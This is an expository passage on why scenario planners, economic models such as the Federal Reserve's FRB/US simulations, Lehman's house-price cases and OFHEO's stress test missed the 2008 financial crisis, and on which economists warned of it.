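An earlier survey, *Cloudy crystal balls* (Greeuw, van Asselt and colleagues, 2000), covered European and global studies of the environment and sustainable development. Many of the scenarios assumed that present conditions would continue for decades, which Greeuw and colleagues thought highly implausible. Most recent studies did include changes, but these were often only incremental. Greeuw and colleagues also sorted surprises by how foreseeable they are, and classed economic recessions, like earthquakes, as certain to happen. If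 they were right, a set of scenarios that covers fifteen years without a recession omits something that is almost sure to happen, even though its date is uncertain.

These findings are not fully independent. Marjolein van Asselt worked on the 2000 survey and was an adviser on van Notten's thesis, so a small Dutch group produced much of the evidence. The Hart-Rudman review came from outside that group, and its findings are similar.

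Postma and Liebl argued in 2005, according to the RAND researchers' summary, that the logic of the grid tends to make planners exclude surprising or paradoxical developments because these look inconsistent or logically impossible. Real crises often contain such developments. The 2008 crisis began in the United States, yet the dollar rose in the following months because frightened investors wanted dollars. A planner checking a story for consistency might well have removed the dollar's rise, and in Constant Renewal the dollar collapses.

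Axes can also rule out combinations that people would welcome. In *Canaries in the Mind*, an article on what the crisis meant for foresight, Wilkinson and Ramirez (2010) give an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. One axis of its scenarios set economic priorities against ecological ones, which left no natural place for a policy that served both. Wilkinson and Ramirez believe the axis strengthened, for at least a decade, the assumption that governments must choose between the two, though they do not measure the effect.

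Planners still need a consistency check, because without one a story could contain anything. A careful team would check whether the causes in a story could produce its effects, rather than whether the result looks familiar. In practice, teams may not even agree on what their axes mean. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt followed a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and found three contradictory interpretations of the same axes. The project continued without agreement, and its several publications treated the axes in different ways.

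### Futurists at work

Published scenario sets do not show which stories a team considered and dropped, so to find out how this happens, someone has to observe the team at work. *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty* (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007) reports on a study that did this. Between 2001 and 2005, two Dutch researchers observed professional futurists at agencies that assess the future for the Dutch government. They recorded meetings, interviewed participants and collected e-mails.

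In one meeting, eight futurists discussed scenarios for the next 40 years. One of them rejected scenarios that departed from historical trends as "not plausible". His colleagues objected. "Why would new circumstances always fit with current trends?" one asked. But the man who asked this later defended a choice in one of the scenarios "because that is the trend". Others who had objected also relied on history to judge whether an idea was realistic.

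A few futurists argued seriously for radical breaks. Their colleagues liked the idea early in a project but increasingly dismissed radical outlooks as exotic, implausible or unrealistic as the work went on. The futurists also sought agreement with outside institutes because the future was uncertain, and one of them noticed that this removed the edges of the ranges. Another admitted that the team took an official European norm as given because the effects on health and nature were so poorly understood, and said they had "got rid of that very large uncertainty".

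In a separate workshop, 18 futurists discussed three attitudes to risk and agreed that their own practice was closest to careful control, in which managers keep a system within its limits. The researchers analysed the workshop's output and concluded that this style of foresight tends to neglect instabilities and shocks.

The researchers studied agencies in one country and do not claim these represent the whole profession. Companies may give their planners more freedom than governments do. But the observations show how a break can disappear without anyone arguing that it is impossible. The Council's scenarios went through three workshops, a conference, a review meeting and a panel of advisers, so colleagues had many chances to smooth them in this way.

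### Plausible or probable?

Scenario planners accused of leaving out unlikely events usually reply that they choose stories for their plausibility, so a low probability is no reason to drop one. Wilkinson and Ramirez, who both worked on scenarios at Oxford, go further and argue that the financial world's attachment to probability prevented it from using scenarios well.

Wilkinson and Ramirez's main case is British. Early in 2007 the Financial Services Authority, which regulated British banks, published scenarios of market trouble. In one, investors rapidly undid trades in which they had borrowed cheaply in one currency to invest in another. In a second, mounting arrears on subprime loans led to larger credit losses. Within months Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied on borrowing from other banks, collapsed. Wilkinson and Ramirez don't know why the warning did not help, but they suggest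 that the bank's own tests may have left out such conditions, or that people may have dismissed the regulator's bad cases as unlikely.

They also point out that bankers and planners mean different things by "scenario". For many financial risk managers, it is an extreme event inside a model, as in a stress test, and they take the model's assumptions as given. A planner's scenario should question those assumptions. With the Swiss franc, a risk manager might have tested the largest jump consistent with data from the years of the cap. A planner would have asked what would happen if the central bank removed the cap.

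This is a good argument against probabilities estimated from calm years, because such estimates make a break look almost impossible. It's a weaker argument for plausibility, because people judge plausibility by their experience too. When the Dutch futurist called a scenario "not plausible", he meant that it violated historical trends. Wilkinson and Ramirez warn against this confusion, and say that a story is plausible if its causal logic holds, whether or not it continues present conditions. But they also say that the builders and users of scenarios produce plausibility together. If the users are bankers who have known only good years, they may judge a collapse implausible as well as improbable.

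Planners also judge the plausibility of one story at a time, so they tend to overrate detailed, familiar stories and underrate breaks that could happen in many ways. If a banking collapse could happen in 20 independent ways, each with a 1% chance in the next ten years, any one of these stories will sound far-fetched, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In a detailed story of five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, every step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A rough probability for the whole class of event, such as the World Economic Forum's rating for a collapse in asset prices, helps to correct this.

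The use of probability cannot fully explain why foresight exercises missed the 2008 crisis. Shell and the Council missed it without using probabilities, while the Forum used them and came closer to foreseeing it. Wilkinson and Ramirez give no example of a bank that did better by relying on plausibility. Their suggestion to use models and scenarios to challenge each other is sensible, but the Northern Rock case shows only that a bank can fail soon after its regulator has described the danger.

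### Does good practice avoid the fault?

Defenders of scenario planning can reply that most of this evidence comes from planning done badly, and some examples support them. Pierre Wack's team at Shell reached its warning about oil by studying the producers one by one, after his first attempt with a grid disappointed him. In the 1990s the Global Scenarios Group, which worked on sustainability, wrote stories of social breakdown and of deep positive change alongside conventional ones.

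The second example is *Global Discontinuity* (2023), which builds on Raskin and Swart's objection to a "narrow bandwidth of scenarios that unfold gradually" from present trends. It calls this narrowness the continuity bias and gives four causes. Scenario writers often believe that change is gradual and that shocks average out over time. Scientists are reluctant to speculate. Governments want scenarios that they can all accept. Models with smooth equations are easier to use than methods that allow for breaks.

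These causes go beyond lapses by individual planners. In 2000 the IPCC's emissions scenarios explicitly left out the "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios in the literature, and the need for consensus among governments ruled out even imaginative scenario titles. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study from the same decade that governments did not run, had more freedom, but its scenarios still followed smooth paths. After 2008 many scenario analysts concluded that short-lived events would not much affect long-term patterns, as Shell did when it kept its energy scenarios. Planners who apply this reasoning to every shock never examine the ones that last.

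The researchers based the four causes on their collective experience and were mainly concerned with global environmental scenarios. They acknowledge two anonymous reviewers' point that planners in business and the military may pay more attention to surprise. Shell's scenario sets from before 2008 give little support to that idea for business.

Before starting work on *Global Trends 2030*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic review of its four previous reports, which went back to 1996-97. According to the Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the reports had been right about directions, such as the rise of China and the decline of Russia, but tended to underestimate the pace of change. The reviewers credited the 2025 report with strong language on shocks, but noted that the word "trends" in the titles suggested continuity. They asked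 for more discussion of crises and discontinuities, and for a framework relating these to trends. None of their six main recommendations, as the Council summarised them, mentions banks or the 2008 crisis.

The review weakens the defence, because it found a general tendency across four reports and more than ten years. The Council had also consulted leading practitioners, including Schwartz, on its 2025 scenarios. If their involvement did not amount to good practice, few organisations could meet the standard.

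Wilkinson and Ramirez were harder on their own profession. They thought foresight was implicated in the crisis, since banks and regulators had used it all along, and that it had at the very least failed to prevent the damage. They also cite William Starbuck's finding that managers blame large failures on unusual causes outside their control and learn little from them. Planners who explain every miss as a misuse of the method run the same risk, because they never question the method itself.

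Planners could test their defence by defining good practice in advance, identifying the scenario sets that followed it, and checking whether those sets contained more of the breaks that later came than other sets did. The RAND researchers working for the European Environment Agency found only one empirical study of how scenarios affect an organisation's performance. It linked their use to higher profits in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, but did not test whether scenarios help anyone prepare for a break.

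## Why did economic models and stress tests miss the crisis?

Unlike most scenario planners, some economists and bank analysts did calculate in advance what a large fall in American house prices would do. Three of these calculations are documented well enough to show what went wrong. The Federal Reserve simulated a 20% fall, but its model did not include the ways the damage could spread through banks. Analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated almost exactly how much subprime loans would lose in a scenario where house prices fell, but they gave that scenario a 5% chance. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy or guarantee much of America's mortgage debt, ran a stress test every quarter using equations that it had fitted to old loans and never updated.

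### A fall in house prices without a banking crisis

Frederic Mishkin, a governor of the Federal Reserve, presented its simulations of a fall in house prices in a 2007 speech, shortly after lenders had begun to abandon commercial paper. The staff used FRB/US, the central bank's main model of the American economy, to simulate a 20% fall spread evenly over 2007 and 2008. Mishkin described a fall of that size as very large by American standards, but after three years simulated output was only about 0.5% lower than it would have been without the fall.

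In the model, falling house prices hurt the economy mainly because homeowners feel poorer and spend less. Households eventually cut their yearly spending by 3.8 cents for every dollar of housing wealth they lose, so a family whose $300,000 home loses a fifth of its value eventually spends about $2,280 less a year. In a harsher version, the staff doubled the effect to 7.6 cents, made it arrive one and a half times as fast, and let recent price falls discourage people from buying homes. Output then fell to 1.5% below the baseline.

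Both results assumed that the Federal Reserve would set interest rates much as it had since 1987. When the staff instead assumed it would respond as well as possible, the output loss shrank to about 0.25% in the standard version and 0.5% in the harsher one, and unemployment rose by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Households adjust their spending slowly, so the Fed had plenty of time to cut rates.

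Output actually fell 4.3% from peak to trough. This understates the gap between the simulations and what happened, because the simulations measured losses against an economy that kept growing. If output had grown at 2.5% a year during the eighteen-month recession, it would have ended up roughly 8% higher than it did. House prices fell more than 20% on some measures, but this explains little of the difference, since scaling the harsher simulated loss up to a 30% fall gives only about 2.3%.

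The simulations left out the run on short-term debt and the credit freeze that followed. The World Economic Forum's experts had left out much the same things in their 2007 rating of an asset-price collapse.

Mishkin knew that a financial breakdown was possible. He said that a shock could leave the financial system unable to supply credit to sound borrowers, that subprime delinquencies had reached 13.5%, and that the American situation "could prove to be different" from earlier ones. But he discussed this separately from the simulations, which estimated the effect of falling house prices, and he did not estimate how a breakdown would affect output.

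Mishkin had some historical grounds for calm. House prices had fallen before the banking crises in Sweden, Norway and Finland in the early 1990s, but loans on commercial property had caused most of the damage. British mortgage lenders had coped fairly well in the same years, although they were repossessing homes at nearly ten times the usual rate of the 1970s. However, these lenders had not relied on complex securities and short-term debt the way American subprime lending did. Mishkin also thought interest rate policy would rarely stop working, except where rates had already reached zero, as in Japan. By the end of 2008 the Federal Reserve had cut its own rate almost to zero.

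### A meltdown with a 5% chance

An investor in subprime loans could go wrong in two ways: by underestimating how badly falling house prices would affect the loans, or by underestimating the chance that prices would fall. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separated the two with a simple equation:

d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*

Here *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time. The first term on the right is the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices, and the second is the path of prices. An analyst who gets the sensitivity right will still expect few foreclosures if she thinks prices will rise.

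To find out which term investors got wrong, Gerardi and colleagues read reports that analysts at five large banks wrote between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, analysts at one bank assigned probabilities to five house-price paths and estimated the losses on a pool of recent subprime loans. The researchers anonymized this bank as "Bank B", but *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) identified it as Lehman Brothers.

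| Lehman's case | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Predicted loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | Between 1% and 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | Between 1% and 6% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% | 50% | Between 1% and 6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years, house prices did slightly worse than in the meltdown case. By 2008 the estimated losses on comparable loans were between 17% and 22%, and by 2012 the forecast was about 22%. Lehman's analysts had therefore come close in estimating how sensitive losses were to house prices, but they were wrong about the path prices would take.

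The meltdown case was easy to ignore because Lehman gave it a probability of only 5%. Its 17.1% loss therefore added only about 0.9 percentage points to the average loss across the five cases, which was somewhere between 3% and 7%. An investor with enough capital to absorb a 10% loss might have felt safe looking only at the average, but on Lehman's own figures had a one-in-five chance of running out, because losses exceeded 10% in both the pessimistic and meltdown cases. Lehman's analysts did not discuss the consequences of a meltdown, although their tables implied that even highly rated securities would suffer.

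A single event cannot prove that a 5% probability was wrong, and the analysts had some evidence for their view. Analysts at another bank pointed out that average American house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, and economists were still arguing over whether houses were overpriced. But those prices were not adjusted for inflation, and a third bank's analysts objected in November 2005 that real house prices had fallen many times. Real prices rose by less than 1% a year from 1890 to 2004, according to a calculation that Foote and colleagues cite. Even Lehman's base case was optimistic compared with that growth rate.

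Analysts were also slow to change their minds. From December 2006, the headlines on one bank's regular house price updates reported signs that the market was stabilising. The September 2007 headline was "Near the bottom", and November's began with "UGLY!" By May 2008, the bank expected prices to fall another 15% within a year.

Standard & Poor's, which rated mortgage securities, made the opposite mistake to Lehman's. Like the Federal Reserve, it tested a severe scenario but underestimated the effects. In September 2005 it modeled prices falling 30% for half of the loans and 10% for the rest, and predicted losses of 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade securities. Analysts at one of the banks ran the same scenario and expected losses more than twice as large.

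The data available before the crisis were good enough to support better forecasts. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to Massachusetts property records from 2000 to 2004, when prices were rising, and then gave it the actual path of prices after 2004. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures among people who bought homes with subprime loans in 2004 and 63% among those who did so in 2005. Löffler (2008) tested whether risk managers could have anticipated the fall in prices. He found that standard statistical models, run on data from 2005 or earlier, would have produced stress scenarios worse than the fall that followed, with probabilities in the range that banks claimed to consider. He concluded that risk managers had not used their tools or that their superiors had overruled them.

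Löffler had the advantage of knowing which market to test. Even a good estimate of losses on the loans would not have told a bank whether it would survive them. In autumn 2005, analysts at one bank noticed that merely downgrading safe securities could be disastrous for investors who had to value their holdings at market prices. Something close to this happened in the summer of 2007, but the analysts had covered the risk only briefly, in a report about other matters. Gerardi and colleagues found no report from 2005 or 2006 that described the whole sequence of events.

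Foote and colleagues argue that bankers mostly believed their own forecasts and were not knowingly selling bad loans to outsiders. The banks that packaged the mortgages kept many of the securities and suffered some of the largest losses, and executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had invested their own money in its mortgage funds. This is good evidence against deliberate fraud as the main cause. It doesn't rule out that incentives had a weaker effect, since people who earn well from a boom have little reason to look hard for signs that it will end.

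### A stress test that nobody updated

By June 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgages. In 1992 Congress had created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to check whether each company had enough capital to survive ten bad years. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish its stress test. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Based on their reported figures, both companies passed the test every quarter from 2002 to mid-2008. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

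Frame, Gerardi and Willen's *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) reconstructs the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO first estimated how the chance of default depended on factors such as a loan's age and its size relative to the home's value. It then applied a bad path for house prices and interest rates to the loans on the companies' books and added up ten years of income and losses.

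OFHEO had estimated the equations from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. By the end of 2007, about 2% of the companies' loans were defaulting within two years, while the equations predicted around 0.5%. Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same equations every quarter on the latest seven years of data, which roughly halved the errors after 2006. The original estimates had become inaccurate because borrowers' behaviour had changed. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had financed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had financed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely to default.

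The house price path was also too mild. OFHEO copied it from Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993, where prices fell 11% from their peak. National prices fell about 18% after 2006 on OFHEO's own index. Worse, prices in the test rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans become increasingly likely to default. But Frame and colleagues don't fault the test merely for being milder than the eventual crash, because a test severe enough to rule out any failure might cost more than it saved.

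Together, the two problems delayed the warning. With OFHEO's equations and price path, the estimated capital needed for these mortgages exceeded the legal minimum only in the third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed. Updating the equations would have moved this to the end of 2007. Also adding data such as credit scores and local unemployment, and using the price path that actually followed 2006, would have moved it to the third quarter of 2006. Nobody could have known that price path in 2006, so only part of this improvement was possible at the time.

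Even the improved test gave no warning before the market turned, because OFHEO counted only the loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A test in 2005 could have included them only if OFHEO had guessed how the companies would lend in future. Congress's auditors had advised against such guesses in 2002, calling them "inherently speculative".

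OFHEO had reasons not to change the equations. The law required a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and number, and any change required a long public procedure. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its annual budget, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Publishing the equations let investors check the test, but it also allowed the companies to take risks that the equations did not capture.

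After an earlier alarm, the companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital quickly or cut back their lending, and Frame and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the crisis worse.

### Why forecasts return to the old average

Updating helped OFHEO's equations only after defaults had begun to rise. This delay is common to most forecasting models, and Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, explain where it comes from. A simplified version of their starting point is

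*y*ₜ = μ + β(*z*ₜ₋₁ − κ) + εₜ

where *y* is the series to forecast, such as economic growth, and μ is its average. The variable *z* might be the supply of credit, κ is the average of *z*, and ε is noise. A location shift changes μ, and a forecaster who keeps the old value is then wrong in the same direction in a typical period, as with Hamilton's equation.

Leaving *z* out of the model does much less harm while conditions stay the same. Credit is sometimes above its average and sometimes below, so the errors are larger but cancel out over time. This helps explain how economists could leave banks out of their models for decades without noticing a systematic error. If the average supply of credit collapses, the errors stop cancelling and the forecasts go wrong in one direction. This is how the location shift is connected to the missing channel in the Federal Reserve's simulations.

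Suppose an economy grows at an annual rate of 3% in each of 60 quarters, then shrinks at an annual rate of 2% in each of the next four. After that year of recession, a forecaster who uses the average of all the data still predicts healthy growth of (60 × 3 − 4 × 2)/64, or about 2.7%. The table compares her forecasts with those of two colleagues, one who repeats the latest value and one who averages the last four.

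| Quarter | Actual growth | Average of all past data | Latest value | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | −2% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 62 | −2% | 2.9% | −2.0% | 1.8% |
| 63 | −2% | 2.8% | −2.0% | 0.5% |
| 64 | −2% | 2.8% | −2.0% | −0.8% |
| 65 | Not yet known | 2.7% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

All three forecasters miss quarter 61 by five points. Their data all come from before the break, so no way of averaging them could reveal it. Castle and Hendry write in *Seeing into the Future* that no known method can protect against a shift that happens after the forecast. The forecaster who repeats the latest value is accurate again after one quarter. But if growth returns to 3% in quarter 65, she misses by five points again, while the forecaster with the long average is almost right. Repeating the latest value works better than the long average if the drop is a regime shift rather than a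 bad year, and at quarter 65 nobody knows which it is.

Repeating the latest value also makes forecasts less accurate in normal times. Suppose growth varies randomly around a constant average with variance σ². The noise in the latest value adds to the noise in the next quarter, so the forecast error has a variance of 2σ². With the average of 60 quarters, it is only σ²(1 + 1/60). If σ is two percentage points, typical errors are about 2.8 points for the latest value and 2.0 for the average. A shift of size *d* adds *d*² to the mean squared error of a forecaster who keeps using the old average, so the latest value becomes the better choice once the shift is larger than about σ, the normal variation from quarter to quarter. Castle and colleagues compare methods of this kind to insurance, which costs a little every year and pays out after a disaster.

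Most professional models share the weakness of a simple average. According to Castle and Hendry, almost all regression models for data over time, and the models of forward-looking households and firms that central banks use, pull their forecasts back towards a fixed long-run path. If the path moves, the forecasts still head for the old one. On a chart of American output, successive two-year forecasts stick up from the falling curve like a hedgehog's spines, because forecasters kept predicting a recovery until output was near its low point.

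Castle and Hendry also forecast British output from 2008 to 2012 and found that a method that adapts quickly made much smaller errors than a conventional one. But they warn against using such a method to choose policies. Repeating the latest value can show that the economy is shrinking, but it can't explain why or show what would stop it.

### What the forecasters concluded

Forecasters miss most recessions, including ordinary ones. Economists at the International Monetary Fund compared private forecasts with outcomes in dozens of countries and found that the typical forecast predicted hardly any recessions a year ahead. Hodgson (2009) reports in *The Great Crash of 2008 and the Reform of Economics* that David Blanchflower, who sat on the Bank of England's interest rate committee in 2008, judged the forecasting models "largely useless". Blanchflower had expected a recession because surveys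 showed that people were losing confidence and worrying about jobs.

Part of this record comes from how economists report forecasts. Suppose next year's growth will be 3% if all goes well and −2% in a recession, and the chance of a recession is *p*. The average forecast is then 3 − 5*p*. With a 20% chance of recession it is 2%, which looks like an ordinary year. It drops below zero only when *p* exceeds 60%. A careful forecaster who publishes only this average will therefore almost never predict a recession, even when she is seriously worried about one. Publishing *p* as well would reveal the worry, as Lehman's table did, although readers might still ignore it.

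The official postmortems blamed assumptions as well as technique. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2011 that groupthink and a belief that large rich economies were unlikely to suffer a major crisis had kept the Fund's staff from recognising the risks. Lehman's analysts made a similar mistake, since they knew what a crash would do but did not expect one. In a 2011 review, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described errors closer to the case of the missing channel. They thought they had misread the housing boom, paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage finance, and underestimated how financial trouble and a weak economy make each other worse.

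In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed its own forecasts and found that it had overestimated growth during both the crisis and the recovery. One would expect this from models that predict a return to the earlier growth trend. Other international bodies had made very similar errors, so comparing forecasts would have given little warning.

Hodgson blames the training of economists, who he says learn mathematical technique at the expense of how real economies and institutions work. He cites a survey of students in leading American graduate programmes, published in 1990, in which only 3% thought a thorough knowledge of the economy was very important for professional success, while 57% thought excellence in mathematics was. This could help explain why economists paid so little attention to the short-term debt that financed mortgage securities. It explains less about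 Lehman's analysts, who knew the mortgage market in detail and still gave the crash a 5% chance.

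## Did anyone see the 2008 crisis coming?

In December 2008 Glenn Stevens, the governor of Australia's central bank, said he did not know anyone "who predicted this course of events". His implication that nobody had was close to literally true, since even the banks' own analysts had never described the whole sequence. But several economists had publicly described large parts of it, some of them years ahead. Those who expected house prices to crash mostly said little about banks, and those who thought the financial system had become fragile said little about houses.

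### Warnings about the financial system

In August 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, presented a paper at central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Most rich countries had brought inflation under control by then, and many economists expected calmer financial markets to follow. Borio and White (2004) argued in *Whither monetary and financial stability?* that success against inflation could make financial crises more likely. If consumer prices are stable, a central bank that watches only inflation has no reason to raise interest rates during a boom. Lending and asset prices can then push each other up for years before both fall.

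They also presented a warning signal that Borio had developed with Philip Lowe. It goes off when private credit, as a share of the economy, is at least 4 percentage points above its trend and share prices are at least 60% above theirs. For each date, Borio and Lowe calculated the trends only from data available at the time. In 20 industrial countries between 1974 and 1999, the signal came three to five years before 11 of the 15 banking crises, and it was wrong only 1% of the time.

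Borio and White did not say where or when the next crisis would come. Their signal probably gave no warning before 2008, because it required a boom in share prices. American share prices had fallen steeply after 2000, and the boom that mattered was in house prices.

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, spoke at the same conference in August 2005. The theme that year was the legacy of Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) begins with the pay of fund managers, which rises steeply after good returns and falls only mildly after bad ones. This rewards managers for taking "tail" risks, which earn a little in most years and occasionally lose a great deal. In Rajan's example, a manager who sells a guarantee against a borrower's default collects a premium every year and seems to beat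 rivals without taking any risk, until the borrower defaults. Managers also have a reason to copy one another, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market.

The insurer AIG had sold guarantees of this kind. By February 2009 it had lost more than $60 billion on them, according to *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's director for financial stability.

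Rajan then asked whether banks could still supply cash in a panic. In 1998, when many companies could no longer sell commercial paper, investors moved their money into banks, and the banks lent it to those companies. Rajan doubted that this would work again. Banks had sold off their ordinary loans but kept some of the riskiest parts, and they could hedge these only if markets were working smoothly. In a panic, investors might distrust the banks as well. He saw a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

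Rajan gave no date and did not predict a fall in house prices. In Bernanke's terms, he described the vulnerabilities but did not specify the trigger. But his doubts about the supply of cash were closer to what happened in August 2007 than anything in the scenarios that Shell or the National Intelligence Council had published.

### Warnings about house prices

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who helped create a leading index of American house prices, wrote in 2005 that falling house and share prices could eventually lead to a worldwide recession. He did not think this inevitable, but considered it a much more serious risk than most people acknowledged. In August 2006, Shiller and his colleague Karl Case wrote of a "significant risk of a very bad period", with rising defaults, serious trouble in financial markets and possibly a recession. They correctly identified housing as the trigger and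 got the order of events right, though they did not claim to be certain.

The Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer credited twelve people, including Shiller, with foreseeing the recession. In *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009), he required analysts to explain how they reached their conclusion and how a property crash would cause a recession. They also had to have made the prediction themselves, in public, with some indication of timing. Bezemer left out Rajan and Borio because they had given no timing. The table shows six of the twelve as he reports them.

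| Who | When | Prediction | How the damage would spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Baker, American think-tank economist | November 2006 | Recession in 2007 | Homeowners spend less and builders stop building |
| Wynne Godley, economist at an American research institute | 2006–2007 | Growth falls almost to zero by 2008 | Households stop adding to their debts |
| Fred Harrison, British commentator | From 2005 | British property market turns in late 2007 or early 2008 | Slump or recession that also weakens the banks |
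| Nouriel Roubini, New York University | 2005–2006 | Real house prices fall at least 30% in three years, with a recession | Households spend less and mortgage lenders get into trouble |
| Robert Shiller, Yale | 2005–2006 | Possible recession "sooner than most of us expected" | Defaults and trouble in financial markets |
| Peter Schiff, American stockbroker | 2006–2007 | Housing bubble bursts and a financial crisis follows | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and much of the financial sector fail |

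Like the Federal Reserve's staff in their simulations, Baker and Godley expected the damage to spread through household spending, but they disagreed with the Fed about the size of the effect. Schiff came closest to predicting the failure of the financial system itself.

Godley had the most explicit method. He started from the fact that one group's spending is always another group's income, so that

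(*S* − *I*) + (*T* − *G*) + (*M* − *X*) = 0

where *S* is private saving, *I* is private investment, *T* is taxes, *G* is government spending, *M* is imports and *X* is exports. Suppose the government runs a surplus of 2% of the economy and imports exceed exports by 4%. The first bracket must then be −6%, which means that households and firms together are spending 6% more than they earn and have to borrow or sell assets to do so. In 2000 Godley and his colleague Randall Wray used this reasoning to argue that American growth depended on rising private debt and would falter when the debt stopped rising.

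In April 2007 Godley and his colleagues forecast that growth would slow almost to zero by 2008, while the Congressional Budget Office expected it to average 2.85% a year until 2010. Godley was much closer. But he also expected growth to recover towards 3% in 2009 and 2010, and the economy was still shrinking in early 2009. His equation can show that borrowing has to slow at some point but not when, as Bezemer concedes, and it has no term for a run on banks.

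### Were they just lucky?

Some people will predict a crash correctly by chance. If 1,000 people comment on the economy in public, and each year one in twenty of them predicts a crash for reasons unrelated to whether one is coming, about 50 will be right when a crash comes. Anyone who looks for them afterwards will easily find twelve.

Bezemer answered this objection by arguing that lucky guessers would give many different reasons, whereas the twelve people he identified shared an approach to the economy that paid attention to credit, debt and balance sheets.

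This answer is not very strong, because pessimists who share a theory can all be wrong for years before they are right. The twelve also had less in common than Bezemer suggests. Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in property prices. Schiff and the newsletter writer Kurt Richebächer belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which regards saving and real investment as the basis of growth. These three mainly shared with Godley a worry about debt, which many people have in any decade.

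Bezemer's condition about timing was also loose. Richebächer wrote in September 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", and American house prices then rose for almost five years. Jakob Madsen, an economist in Copenhagen, said in 2003 that the worst recession since the Second World War was on its way. The Australian economist Steve Keen thought in December 2006 that his country's domestic economy might already be in recession. Bezemer supported Keen's case with official forecasts from 2009 that the economy would shrink that year. It grew, and Australia avoided a recession during the crisis.

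To judge a warning, one needs to know how often it was given before crises and how often at other times. People who predict a crash every year will have warned of every crisis, but their warnings carry no information. Bezemer's list covers only people who were right, or seemed to be, so it can't show how many others used the same reasoning and were wrong. Borio and Lowe give both rates for their signal, which went off before 73% of crises and wrongly only 1% of the time. Their signal is therefore better evidence than Bezemer's list that a crisis can be foreseen, although they did not predict this one.

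The twelve still deserve some credit. Baker forecast that the American economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007. It grew by about 2%, but the recession began that December, so his error was small compared with those of most forecasters. *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* (Bezemer, 2009) points out that in August 2007 the OECD still expected a "soft landing" in the United States.

### Why nobody acted on the warnings

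Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied to Rajan on the morning of his speech with serious arguments, set out in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). He argued that growth and inflation had varied much less over the previous twenty years than before, and that banks had gone on lending between 2001 and 2003 even though share prices collapsed and defaults rose. Japan had suffered the worst financial troubles of any rich country in the previous fifteen years, and it had kept the traditional banks that Rajan thought safer. Most fund managers worked for institutions that had to protect their reputations, and Kohn expected these employers to stop them from chasing short-term gains.

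Kohn relied mostly on the good results of the previous twenty years, though he accepted that investors might overestimate the power of central banks to keep the economy steady. Rajan had said in his speech that a long calm is no evidence that rare disasters have become less likely. He had also asked whether the earlier shocks were a good test, since a collapse in share prices may do less harm than a collapse in credit. He supported his view with an argument about incentives and a few charts suggesting that banks were no safer than before. Nobody could have settled the question with the data of 2005, because no large shock to credit had yet tested the new system.

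The British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), gave a more detailed warning in its outlook for 2007, published on 31 January. The trade magazine Global Custodian summarised it in *Prepare For The End Of The World, FSA Warns Banks*. The FSA expected stability to continue, but thought a shock would now do much more damage than two or three years earlier. It described three alternative scenarios: an influenza pandemic, a worldwide rise in the price investors charge for risk, and worsening consumer credit. It also told firms that some might be underestimating the probability of severe events. MoneyWeek's *Why investors should plan for hard times* commented that "no one's paying any attention" to the risks.

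Wilkinson and Ramirez could only guess at why the scenarios did not help Northern Rock, but the FSA's wording suggests some reasons. The FSA said its scenarios were not models for every firm to follow and told firms to use those most relevant to their own business, so Northern Rock could ignore them. The subprime scenario was about credit losses, but Northern Rock was not mainly a subprime lender, and most of its borrowers were paying on time. It failed because other banks and investors stopped lending to it. The scenario did not include that risk, so a manager at Northern Rock could have read it carefully and still felt safe.

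Like the World Economic Forum, the FSA had named a trigger but not how the damage would spread. It also said high consumer borrowing was not a problem for financial stability.

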